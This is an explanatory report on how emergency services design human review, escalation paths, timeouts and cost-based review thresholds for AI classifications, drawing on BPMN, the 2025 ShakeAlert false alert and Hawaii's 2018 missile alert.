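# Human Review and Escalation of AI Classifications in Emergency Management

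## Where does a person check the AI in an emergency system?

Emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) to rate the urgency of calls, flag smoke in camera images, grade damaged buildings in aerial photographs and find requests for help in the messages that people post after a disaster. In each case, the AI gives the input a label, or classification, such as "life threat", "smoke" or "destroyed building". Some of these labels are wrong, which can send a crew out for nothing or leave a caller without one, so services usually keep a person in the process. In human review, a reviewer confirms, changes or rejects the label. In escalation, a case passes to someone else because the reviewer cannot settle it or does not get to it in time.

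### From report to response

When a resident phones during a storm because a tree has come through the roof, software transcribes the call and a model labels the text "life threat" or "no life threat". The model often adds a confidence score, which should express how likely the label is to be right. A reviewer (in a call centre, often the call taker or dispatcher) may then read the transcript, replay part of the call and keep or change the label. A dispatcher sends a crew. If the hazard threatens many people at once, an official or an automatic system also issues a warning. Finally, the centre stores a record of the call, the AI's label, the reviewer's decision and what the crew found at the house. The crew's findings are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can work out later whether the reviewer was right to overrule the model.

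In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies and derived a similar sequence of four layers: perception and monitoring, data and decision-making, automated response and control, and feedback and learning. There is no separate layer for the human check. They define this kind of automation as working with "minimal human intervention" and list opaque coordination between people and machines as one of the field's persistent problems.

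The designer has to choose at what point a person reviews the AI's label. A reviewer who checks it before dispatch can stop a wrong response. After dispatch, the reviewer can recall a crew or cancel a warning, but a week later they can only correct the record and help improve the model.

### False alarms and misses

An AI raises a false alarm when it labels a harmless situation, such as a branch on a lawn, a "life threat", and it makes a miss when it labels a situation as safe but somebody is in trouble. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 5 calls in 100 involve a threat to life, a model that labels every call "no life threat" is 95% accurate but misses all five.

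On an individual call, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or, if nobody catches it, a crew's trip, while a miss may lead to a death. A miss can also go unnoticed for longer. A crew that answers a false alarm finds out on arrival that nothing is wrong, but no crew goes to a call that the AI has filed as routine, so the error can last until the caller rings again. If reviewers check only the alarms, they will remove false alarms but leave every miss in place.

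The agency must decide how many wasted trips it will accept to avoid one missed heart attack, since the model cannot supply that number. A missed emergency is usually the worse error, but a false alarm can be worse when an alert goes to a whole region. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, uses seismic algorithms rather than a language or image model, but it too can miss real events and raise false alarms. On December 4, 2025, it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. According to USGS (2026), the processing centre misinterpreted data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border, three of which gave false readings because of a communications malfunction. The alert went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems, and reached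 people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a letter to USGS, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) complained of confusion among emergency managers and the public.

The US Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that ShakeAlert also missed 12 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more that caused some shaking in the alerting region. "Some shaking" could describe a wide range of intensities. Missing a tremor that rattles shelves may well do less harm than sending a false alert across the Bay Area, particularly if people who have had one false alert take the next alert less seriously.

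### Four arrangements

In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace engineers' debate about how to divide work between people and machines back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from fully manual work to full automation, and at the levels in between the human may decide, approve or veto. For emergency classifications, four arrangements cover most cases.

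In a **gate**, nothing goes out until a person confirms it. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes one example, DisasterResponseGPT, a language-model system that drafts disaster response plans within seconds and submits them for human validation. A gate is good at stopping false alarms because a person checks every alarm before it goes out. It stops misses only if the reviewer also sees the cases that the AI has labelled harmless. The check delays every case, and nothing goes out while the reviewer is away.

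**Selective review** sends only some cases to a person and lets the rest proceed on the AI's label. The service needs a rule for choosing those cases, such as a confidence below some threshold. AIDR, a platform that sorts social media messages in a crisis, is a partial example. People label a small subset of a large stream of tweets, though mainly to teach the model rather than to check particular messages. Even this limited work can tire people, and Domfeh and Dancy name annotation fatigue as one of AIDR's limits. Irons and colleagues note that when a task outgrows what people can process, a service can split the load between human and AI in various ways, but each of them leaves some cases with no human involved.

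When the AI is an **adviser**, a person handles the case and makes the decisions, and the AI gives prompts. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an information sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes AI in call centres as a decision-support tool; one use is to alert a supervisor when certain keywords come up in a call. This arrangement adds little delay, because the call taker would be doing the work anyway. But it can be unclear whether the person checked the AI's output, because a call taker who ignores a prompt may have weighed it and disagreed, or may never have noticed it.

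In an **AI front line**, which reverses this arrangement, the AI handles the case alone and hands it to a person when it detects danger. In Jefferson County, an AI assistant takes up to 40% of administrative calls, according to CISA. Staffing drives much of the interest. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that receive many non-emergency calls, and reports that some of these centres now leave those calls to AI. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) covers one such centre, Westcomm Regional Dispatch, which planned to introduce AI in phases, with support for several languages.

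The handover to a person is the weak point of the front line because it depends on the same AI that may have misjudged the call. If someone rings the non-emergency number about a noisy neighbour and mentions chest pain in passing, the AI has to recognise that the chest pain matters, because no human is listening. Keeping the AI to non-emergency lines makes such calls rarer but doesn't eliminate them, since callers sometimes choose the wrong number.

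General research leans against letting the machine decide when the stakes are high. Irons and colleagues cite a recommendation from 2000, by Parasuraman and co-authors, for low to moderate automation of decisions and actions in such settings. The reason is the "out-of-the-loop error", in which a person who has had no part in a case lacks the awareness to take it over when the automation fails. A dispatcher who takes over a call midway from an AI front line is in that position. Irons and colleagues also find that the need for scale is perhaps the strongest reason to automate, and a disaster creates that need within minutes. They tried their criteria on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation, so their advice applies to emergency work by analogy.

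A centre can combine these arrangements. It can have AI answer its administrative number first, have AI advise the people who take 911 calls, and require a person to approve any message before it goes to the general public.

### The time budget

How much checking a service can do depends on the time between when the AI produces a label and when a response stops being useful. For earthquake warnings, that time is very short. USGS's strategy document *ShakeAlert* describes "seconds of warning" before strong shaking arrives, which is enough to trigger automated protective actions.

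On December 9, 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 63 kilometres east of Carson City. According to ShakeAlert's own summary of the event, the first message came 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began and the final one at 36.5 seconds. In the 20 seconds between them, the magnitude estimate rose from 5.7 to 5.8 and the location error shrank from 5.1 to 2.6 kilometres, so waiting for the better estimate would have brought very little benefit.

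Delivering an alert also takes time. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* is a thought experiment about the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. It assumes a delay of 1 second for alerts to the computers of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, 4 seconds for a phone app and 8 seconds for a Wireless Emergency Alert. Phone users in Santa Cruz, Monterey and San Jose would have felt the shaking before the alert arrived.

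Strong shaking spreads at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so a ten-second human check before each alert would extend the radius of the area that gets no warning by about 35 kilometres. At that speed, shaking from the 2024 earthquake would have reached Carson City after about 18 seconds. Even without any delivery delay, the first message would have given the city less than two seconds' warning. There is no time for a person to approve an earthquake alert before it is sent, but people can test the system's algorithms and sensors beforehand and cancel a bad alert afterwards, as the USGS did in December 2025.

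An emergency call allows some time for review, though seldom as much as a reviewer would like. Rereading a transcript takes seconds, while replaying the call or ringing back takes minutes, and somebody may be waiting for an ambulance. Domfeh and Dancy report an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the habit of sticking too close to the first answer one sees. Participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds, so even with the longer time they accepted a third of the wrong predictions. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving reviewers more time for cases where the AI's confidence is low, which helps only to the extent that low confidence goes with error. The experiments did not use live calls, so the percentages do not carry over to a dispatch room, but more time probably helps reviewers catch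 errors there too.

Damage assessment is one of the slower tasks in emergency management. Officials who grade buildings after a hurricane may have days, which is enough time for a second reviewer, new photographs or a site visit. The time available depends on how the images are used, though. A search team wants to know within hours which houses have collapsed, while the office that pays repair grants can use the same images and wait for someone to inspect the houses in person.

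### How common is AI in US call centres?

The most recent figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December 2026 that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure combines centres that use AI in daily work with centres that are running a trial and centres that may only have seen a demonstration. The share using AI routinely is therefore at most 42%, and the combined figure does not show how much lower it is. The 740 respondents were also individuals, so the survey did not necessarily cover 740 centres.

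A second headline shows how imprecise such numbers are. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) covers research by APCO International, the association of public safety communications officials, and RapidSOS, a company that sells AI to 911 centres. It appeared within a day of Carey's article and lists the same three priority uses, so both apparently describe the same survey. "Exploring" presumably includes centres that have not yet started evaluating anything.

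Those three priority uses are call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks like these, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Using AI to handle non-emergency calls is the same arrangement as the AI front line. Transcription and translation are not classifications, but a mistake in either can make the later classification wrong, for example if a transcript omits the "not" from "he's not breathing".

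The percentages count centres with some interest in AI. They do not show the review rate (the share of all AI classifications that a person looks at) or how many centres use each arrangement. Outsiders may not know that a centre uses AI. Seattle's fire department, for example, analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

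### A county in a storm

Real centres publish few figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the resident with the tree in the roof lives in a county whose operations room receives 150 storm reports an hour. An AI labels each report as a life threat or not. The county uses selective review with a review rate of 20%, so 30 reports an hour go to a person and 120 proceed on the AI's label alone. Two reviewers are on duty, and each case takes one of them three minutes.

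| Quantity | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Storm reports | 150 |
| Reports sent to review (20%) | 30 |
| Reports that proceed without review | 120 |
| Cases that two reviewers can finish, at three minutes each | 40 |
| Reviewer time needed, out of 120 minutes available | 90 minutes |

On these numbers, the reviewers can keep up and are busy three-quarters of the time. The same staff could not run a gate, because checking all 150 reports would take 450 minutes of work an hour. That would require eight reviewers with hardly a pause between cases. The county avoids hiring six more reviewers by leaving 120 labels an hour unchecked. If one in fifty of those labels is wrong, two or three errors an hour go through, and some of them may be misses.

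## How are the review task and the escalation path built?

In the storm-hit county, 30 reports an hour go to two reviewers. Software has to offer each report to someone on duty, detect when nobody has answered and respond. Organisations often plan this kind of work in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a notation for drawing processes as diagrams that people can read and a program called a process engine can run. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes BPMN. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2024) call it the de facto standard for process diagrams in *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows*.

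No emergency service appears to have published a BPMN model of how its staff check AI labels, or the time limits for those checks. The county's workflow and time limits are therefore invented, but the workflow's elements come from the standard, OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation*.

### From the call to the crew

Suppose the resident with the tree in the roof says that nobody is hurt, then mentions a parent upstairs who isn't answering. The model labels the call "no life threat" with 62% confidence. The case moves through these steps:

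1. **Start event.** The transcript of the call arrives, and the engine opens a case.
2. **Service task.** The engine calls an automated service, in this case the AI model, which returns the label and the confidence score.
3. **Exclusive gateway.** The engine tests the result against a set of conditions and sends the case down exactly one path: to dispatch, to the routine list or to a person.
4. **User task.** A reviewer works on the case with the help of software, and the engine waits for the answer.
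5. **Boundary events.** Timers and an escalation event sit on the border of the review step and start other paths if the reviewer is late or undecided.
6. **End event.** The case closes with a crew on its way or with the report on the routine list.

If the model returns a label but no confidence score, the case may not meet any of the gateway's conditions. Under OMG's BPMN standard, the designer can mark one path as the default for such cases. Without a default path, the engine raises a runtime exception and the call gets stuck. The county makes human review the default so that a person handles cases with missing data. Deciding which conditions should send a case to review is harder, and BPMN does not help with it.

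BPMN also has a "manual task", which a person does without the engine tracking its start or completion. A supervisor who glances over a call taker's shoulder is doing a manual task. The supervisor may catch an error, but the engine can't put a timer on the check, which leaves no record.

### Timers, escalations and errors

When an interrupting timer fires, the engine ends the review and moves the case along another path. A non-interrupting timer opens a second path while the reviewer keeps working. The county uses both. At two minutes, a non-interrupting timer sends the shift supervisor a message that the case is still open. At six minutes, an interrupting timer moves the case from the reviewer to the supervisor.

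The documentation of SpiffArena, an open-source workflow tool, illustrates the interrupting kind with a manager who has a fixed time to assess a request. When the time runs out, the manager can no longer open the original task. A county reviewer about to answer at 5 minutes 55 seconds could lose the case in the same way, along with any unsaved notes.

A non-interrupting timer can cause duplicate work. After it fires, two paths run for the same case, and if both lead to "send a crew", the county sends two crews. OMG advises designers to give the timer's path its own end event, so the path stops after the supervisor gets the message.

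In BPMN, an error always ends the activity in which it occurs, while an escalation by default leaves the activity running and brings in someone else. The county treats a crashed model server as an error because classification can't continue, so the engine sends the call to a reviewer without an AI label. The county treats a reviewer's "cannot tell" as an escalation because the reviewer can stay on the line with the caller while the supervisor reads the transcript.

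Engines differ in how they carry out an escalation. Camunda, a widely used engine, lets a designer catch an escalation only on the border of a sub-process (a group of steps) or of a separate process that the main one calls, according to the *Escalation Events* page of its manual, so a county using Camunda has to wrap its review task in a sub-process. If the diagram has nothing to catch the escalation, the standard leaves the result "unspecified", according to a passage in the OMG issue tracker, so a reviewer could press "cannot tell" without any supervisor being notified. In *Clarify the possible catchers of error and escalation events*, Scheithauer (2021) asked OMG to settle where in a process an escalation can be caught, and OMG lists the request as open.

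The standard's text also conflicts with its file format. The text makes an escalation non-interrupting by default, while the file format makes it interrupting. An engine that reads a diagram with the setting left blank may therefore cancel the reviewer's task. Camunda's *Escalation Boundary Event not cancel activity by default* records this as a bug, with the resolution "Won't Fix". A designer can avoid the problem by always specifying the setting, and can also press "cannot tell" in a test to check that the supervisor's phone rings.

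### The life of a user task

BPMN records little about a user task beyond who owns it and how urgent it is. For the rest, OMG refers designers to an OASIS specification, *Web Services – Human Task* (2010). IBM (2025) documents a task life cycle of this kind. The task is "ready" once the engine has created it and offered it to everyone in a role, which in the county means both reviewers on shift. When one of them claims it, it becomes "reserved" and has a single owner, so the two don't review the same call. It is "in progress" once work starts, and it ends as "completed" or "failed". A reviewer who has to leave can release the task, which makes it available to the group again.

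Claiming a task can also hide the fact that nobody is working on it. If a reviewer claims the tree call and then has to deal with a caller who needs an ambulance, the other reviewer still sees the tree call as taken. The county's six-minute limit therefore starts when the engine creates the task, whether or not anyone has claimed it. Since a review takes three minutes, any report that waits more than three minutes for a free reviewer will exceed the limit, which may happen often in a busy hour.

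In IBM's *State transition diagrams for to-do tasks*, a task becomes "escalated" if nobody claims or completes it in time, or if an authorised user escalates it by hand. It keeps that mark from then on, so the county can later find every case that ran late, including those that a reviewer did finish.

An expired review task needs its own end state. If the system marked it "completed" and left the AI's label unchanged, the log would record that a person agreed with the label when nobody had reviewed it.

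### The reviewer's screen

OMG makes the description of a user task's screen optional and doesn't define what it should contain, so the agency has to decide. For the tree call, the county's reviewer sees the following:

| On the screen | In the tree call |
|---|---|
| Source evidence | The transcript, and the recording cued to the sentence about the parent upstairs |
| AI label | "No life threat" |
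| Uncertainty | 62% confidence |
| Reason for review | Confidence below the county's limit |
| Deadline | 4 minutes 10 seconds left, then the case goes to the supervisor |

The source evidence is the most important thing to show a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the label and a summary can check whether they agree, but cannot tell that the transcript dropped a word. Knowing why a case was sent for review helps the reviewer decide where to look. They should listen to the recording if the audio was poor, for example, or check the map if two addresses conflict. Experiments on human judgement are more useful than process design for deciding whether reviewers should see the AI's label before forming their own view.

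The county lets reviewers answer "life threat", "no life threat" or "cannot tell". Without the third option, an unsure reviewer would have to guess, and the guess would look the same in the record as a firm decision. Tired reviewers may also choose "cannot tell" to avoid deciding, so anyone who selects it must give a reason on the form. The next step depends on that reason. If the recording is unclear, somebody should call the resident back, since a supervisor can't hear it any better. Medical questions should go to a paramedic or nurse, and only questions about priorities or resources need to go to a manager.

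The county logs the model version and the label and confidence exactly as the reviewer saw them. It also logs when the engine created the task, when the reviewer claimed, opened and answered it, and every timer that fired. The record includes the reviewer's identity, answer and reason, and the county later adds what the crew found at the house. The county needs the version number because a supplier may update the model in the middle of a storm season, and without it the county would mix two models' errors.

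### The escalation path

An escalation path sets out who gets an unresolved case, in what order and for how long. The county's path is short because somebody may be hurt:

| Who | Receives the case when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The gateway sends it to a person | 6 minutes, including waiting |
| Shift supervisor | The reviewer answers "cannot tell", two reviewers disagree, or the 6 minutes run out | 2 minutes |
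| No one: the system sends a crew | The supervisor hasn't answered | None |

The tree call can wait at most eight minutes before a crew goes out. Adding a duty manager and an outside specialist to the path would bring in more knowledge, but each extra level would lengthen the maximum wait. Damage assessment allows a longer path. A grader who can't tell from an aerial photograph whether a wall has collapsed can pass it to a structural engineer, who may have a day to ask for another picture.

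Some cases deserve a second opinion even if the first reviewer is confident. BPMN supports this with the multi-instance task, which creates several copies of a task for different people to do at the same time. The designer can add a completion condition, and when the answers meet it, the engine cancels the copies that are still open. For a possible life threat, the county could set the condition to "either reviewer answers 'life threat'", so that a crew would leave as soon as one reviewer gave that answer.

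The rule for combining two reviewers' answers greatly affects their error rates. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 10% of real life threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless reports, and their mistakes are independent. If one "life threat" answer is enough to send a crew, the pair misses only 1% of real threats (0.10 × 0.10) but wrongly flags 9.75% of harmless reports. If both have to say "life threat", the pair wrongly flags only 0.25% of harmless reports but misses 19% of real threats, nearly twice as many as one reviewer working alone. The 1% figure is probably too low in practice, because both reviewers see the same AI label and read the same faulty transcript, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

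Reviewers who disagree can reach a decision in the same ways as a group of AI agents. Ait and colleagues list several, including voting, debating until the members agree, and letting a member in a manager's role decide. Debate can run past a dispatch room's two-minute limit, and a vote between two people can tie, so the room does best to name one person who decides. The county's supervisor sees both answers with the reasons, and the log keeps both. Disagreement between two competent reviewers often means that the category is vague, and the county may want to rewrite its definition of "life threat".

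Context tends to get lost at handover. When a case moves to the supervisor, or a reviewer releases it at the end of a shift, the notes, the playback position and a record of any call-backs should go with it. Otherwise the next person has to start again with less time left. New information can also arrive during a review, for instance if the resident rings back to say that the parent is downstairs and fine. OMG's standard includes a travel-booking example in which a non-interrupting message event allows a customer to update credit card details while the booking continues. The county can use the same type of event to add the second call to the open case, so that it doesn't become a separate report handled by a reviewer who doesn't know about the first.

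### Cancelling an action

Someone may find an error after the crew has already left. BPMN handles this with compensation, which undoes a step the process has already finished. OMG's specification allows compensation only where the designer has attached an undo step in advance. For example, the engine can't recall a crew unless the designer attached a "recall crew" step to the "send crew" step.

Recalling a crew from a real emergency turns a correct response into a miss. The county therefore lets any reviewer send a crew, but only the supervisor can recall one, after speaking to the caller or the crew. A false public warning, however, keeps doing harm until someone withdraws it, so every shift should include at least one person who may cancel a warning without waiting for permission from an official who could be asleep. That person should have the cancellation text ready to send.

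### If nobody answers

The last row of the county's escalation path is a timeout default, which states what the system does when everybody is late. The three basic choices carry different risks:

| Default | What happens to the tree call | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A crew goes out | A false alarm: the crew may find nothing and be away from a real emergency |
| Hold | The call stays in the queue until someone answers | A miss: the parent upstairs may be badly hurt |
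| Pass on | Another person gets the call | Delay, and then the same problem if that person doesn't answer either |

In the county, "act" means sending a crew regardless of the AI's label. If a designer had the system act on the label instead, it would file the tree call as routine because the label is "no life threat". That would carry the same risk as holding the call.

Passing a case on makes sense as long as someone further along can answer, but at the end of the chain the designer must choose between acting on the case and holding it. The choice depends on how many wasted trips the agency will accept to avoid one miss. Let *p* be the share of timed-out cases that are real life threats, and suppose the county would accept 20 wasted trips to prevent one miss. Acting on every timed-out case produces an average of 1 − *p* wasted trips per case. Holding them all misses an average of *p* threats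 per case, which the county considers as bad as 20*p* wasted trips. Acting is therefore better if 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/21 (about 5%). The calculation assumes that crews are available. In a severe storm they may not be, and each wasted trip then does more harm.

### The false earthquake alert of 2025

ShakeAlert has to send alerts by default because holding them for human review would use up too much of the warning time. The official ShakeAlert record of its false alert on December 4, 2025 puts the first message at 8:07:09 a.m. local time. For an earthquake of the kind the system had inferred, the predicted shaking was moderate in Carson City about 7 seconds later, light in Reno after about 12 seconds, and light in South Lake Tahoe after about 15. A ten-second human check would have used up all of Carson City's warning and left Reno with about two seconds.

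Software therefore has to do the checking beforehand. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirms that the system had safeguards against such signals and that they "proved insufficient". Three stations had communications faults, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up local noise in a town. USGS is changing how the software recognises false triggers but is keeping the requirement for extremely rapid detection.

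A later check could have used better evidence. The false alert relied on data from five stations throughout. When a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits, California, in June 2026, the system sent its first message after 5.5 seconds, and by its final message, at 31.4 seconds, it was using data from 200 stations (USGS, 2026). Station density varies between regions, so the comparison is rough, but a strong earthquake should soon register at many more than five stations. In BPMN terms, the designer could add a second path that starts when the alert is sent, counts the stations half a minute later, and calls a seismologist if the number hasn't grown.

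USGS staff review messages for earthquakes of estimated magnitude 4.0 or more, but this review is for the summaries posted afterwards. Reports differ on how quickly people cancelled the false alert. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* put the cancellation at roughly an hour after the alert, while the television station KION put it at several minutes. The two reports may refer to different events, such as the removal of the web page and the formal notice. USGS's January account gives no time, although the time to cancellation is one of the most important figures for a system that can't check before it acts.

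### Hawaii's missile alert of 2018

On January 13, 2018, the State Warning Point of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent a ballistic missile alert to the whole state, according to the state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018). The alert read, "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." No AI was involved, but the case is useful because a person made the decision and the review and cancellation steps around that person failed.

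The false Hawaii missile alert was sent during an exercise. In its preliminary findings, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, blamed a miscommunication between the night shift and the day shift, according to Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack Of Safeguards Led to False Alarm*. The FCC could not yet tell whether the warning officer had mistaken the drill for a real attack or had sent the alert by accident. Its final report concluded that the officer believed the attack was real, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, a notice from NPSTC, a public safety communications council.

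An officer who believes a missile is coming will click "yes" on an "Are you sure?" prompt. A second officer who knew about the drill could have stopped the alert. Requiring a second officer's approval also delays real alerts, so the rule needs a time limit measured in seconds and a default action if the second officer doesn't respond in time. For a missile warning, the default would probably have to be sending the alert.

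The greater failure was the delay in correcting the alert. In its written statement to Congress, the FCC found that staff realised the mistake very quickly but took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alerting system. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* adds that the agency made its first authoritative announcement, on social media, at 8:20 a.m., 13 minutes after the alert. The alert therefore went out at 8:07, and the correction followed through the same channels at about 8:45. In the 25 minutes between the announcement and the correction, residents who didn't follow the agency online could have had only the false alert on their phones. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, said that the delay made the panic worse.

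The state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, Next TV reported. In BPMN terms, it had a "send alert" step with no compensation attached. The agency could have prepared a cancellation message for the same channels and named someone on each shift to send it. A timer could have passed the job to a deputy if no correction had gone out within, say, two minutes. These measures take little effort and don't slow down a real alert.

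Such mistakes continue. On November 30, Chitnis (2026) reported in *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* that officials had set off sirens along the Washington coast prematurely and were reviewing their procedures. A tsunami from Alaska normally takes hours to reach Washington. With that much time, a short wait for confirmation does little harm, and the earthquake system's reason for acting first doesn't apply.

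### AI agents inside the process

So far, the AI in the county has returned one label per call. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps and tools. The county could use one to classify the tree call, call the resident back, look up the address and decide whether a person needs to see the case. Researchers have recently studied how much of such a workflow the agent should control and how much should follow a fixed process.

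Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents*, compared four arrangements. In two, an agent runs everything, either with no fixed rules or with the rules written into its instructions. In the other two, a fixed process calls agents for single tasks, with or without telling them the rules. The researchers built all four for a simulated room in which the agent adjusts the lighting. One example rule is that the light must go off after ten hours. A process that includes this rule can guarantee that the light goes off, but an agent that only has the rule in its instructions may not comply.

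Two of their observations apply directly to review tasks. Agents have trouble enforcing time limits because nobody can predict how long a language model will take to reason, so the timers should sit in the process. Timing was especially difficult in their simulation, which compressed 12 hours into 72 seconds, with a check every second, and used fairly small models. A six-minute limit in a dispatch room is much easier to enforce, but the county needs its timer to fire even when the agent has stalled, and a timer inside the agent can't do that, however capable the model is. They also advise against relying on agents to keep the log, even when the agents have a logging tool.

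*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. It describes SemTalk, software that turns a BPMN diagram into a running workflow. The process controls the order of steps, the gateways and the human approvals, while an agent decides how to do the single task it receives. Most of the paper's authors work for the company behind SemTalk, and their examples come from ordinary business, so the paper offers a design but no evidence from emergency work. The design would still suit the county, because an agent could investigate the tree call by any method but couldn't skip the reviewer, since the path to dispatch would run through the user task.

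SemTalk also lets one agent call another as a tool. That tool may contain a whole process involving people, and the calling agent needs no information about it. This is risky in emergency work because the agent may be waiting for a reviewer who is away while the outer process shows only a slow tool. An escalation inside the inner process also has to reach someone outside it, and Scheithauer found this part of BPMN unclear. The county would need a timer on the whole tool call as well as the one on the review task.

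Standard BPMN has no symbol for how reliable an agent is, so a designer can only write a comment on the diagram. Ait and colleagues propose a trust score from 0 to 100 for an agent or a task, which a gateway can use to choose the next step. They also propose a "human reflection" loop, in which a person gives feedback and the agent tries again. An ordinary engine can already store a confidence score as data and test it at a gateway, as the county's does, so the main gain is that a reader can see the uncertainty on the diagram. A fixed score for an agent also gives little help with a particular call. If an agent is right 90% of the time and has a trust score of 90, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it classified the tree call correctly. The feedback loop suits damage reports better than live calls, but even for damage reports it needs a limit on the number of rounds, which BPMN's standard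 loop already provides.

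## Which AI classifications should go to a person?

The county has to write the condition that determines when its process engine sends a storm report to a reviewer. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard starting point in 1970. It is a rule for when a classifier should withhold a decision, which researchers call the reject option. The rule weighs the effort of a check against the harm from the mistakes that the check would prevent.

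### The cost rule

The county can do three things with a report: file it as routine, send a crew, or have a reviewer decide. Suppose it values a missed threat at 100, a needless dispatch at 5 and a review at 1. Only the ratios matter, and these match the county's earlier view that preventing one miss is worth 20 wasted trips. If *p* is the probability that the report is a real life threat, each choice has an average cost:

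| Choice | Average cost | At *p* = 0.02 | At *p* = 0.50 | At *p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as routine | 100*p* | 2 | 50 | 90 |
| Send a crew | 5(1 − *p*) | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Review by a perfect reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review by someone who misses 10% of threats | 1 + 10*p* | 1.2 | 6 | 10 |

With a perfect reviewer, a review costs less than filing the report if 100*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.01, and less than sending a crew if 5(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* < 0.80. Review therefore costs least when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.80. That range includes a report the model calls 98% safe, because a 2% chance of losing 100 costs 2 on average, twice as much as a review.

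The range starts so low because a miss does much more harm than a wasted trip. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for the simpler case in which either error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of *c*. Under that rule, a person should see the case if *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a report with a 98% chance of being safe would go through unchecked.

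If the reviewer overlooks 10% of real threats, the range shrinks to about 0.011 to 0.27. The upper limit drops steeply because the alternative there is to send a crew, which misses no threats. The lower limit barely moves, since filing the report is the alternative there and would miss every threat. At *p* = 0.50, sending crews wastes 2.5 on average. A review would avoid that waste, but the reviewer would also hold back a crew from one real threat in ten, at an average cost of 5.

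The model labelled the call about the tree "no life threat" with 62% confidence, so *p* is 0.38 if that confidence is accurate. The call should go to a reviewer if that reviewer never misses a threat. If the reviewer misses 10% of threats, sending a crew at once has a lower expected loss (3.1 against 4.8), and review is better only if the reviewer misses fewer than about 5.5%. Giving reviewers the cases nearest to 50% would use their time on calls that should already have a crew. They would do more good checking reports that look fairly safe.

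The cost of a review also changes from hour to hour, because each report sent to a busy reviewer delays others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) proved that the best threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a busy hour raises the cost of a review from 1 to 3, the range for a perfect reviewer narrows to between 0.03 and 0.40.

No emergency service appears to have published how serious it considered each kind of error when setting its thresholds. *CRS-Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting emergency patients, treats a miss as the worse error, as the county does. *InTriage* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that call takers in Singapore rate about 45% of emergency calls too high and about 5% too low. That pattern fits a service that fears misses more than wasted trips, though the rates also depend on how many callers are seriously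 ill.

### Is the confidence score a probability?

To apply Chow's rule, a service only needs to know which side of a limit *p* falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. It doesn't need the exact value of *p*, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know in practice. With a limit of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. But the county's lower limit of 0.01 leaves much less room for error. If the model gives 0.005 to reports with a real risk of 0.02, all of them go unreviewed.

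Some "confidence" scores measure something other than probability. InTriage, a system that He and colleagues built and Singapore's civil defence force has tested, raises its confidence score each time the caller answers a question in the official protocol. It recommends a priority once the score passes a threshold. The score therefore measures how complete the questioning is, and it can be high even when the caller's condition is hard to judge.

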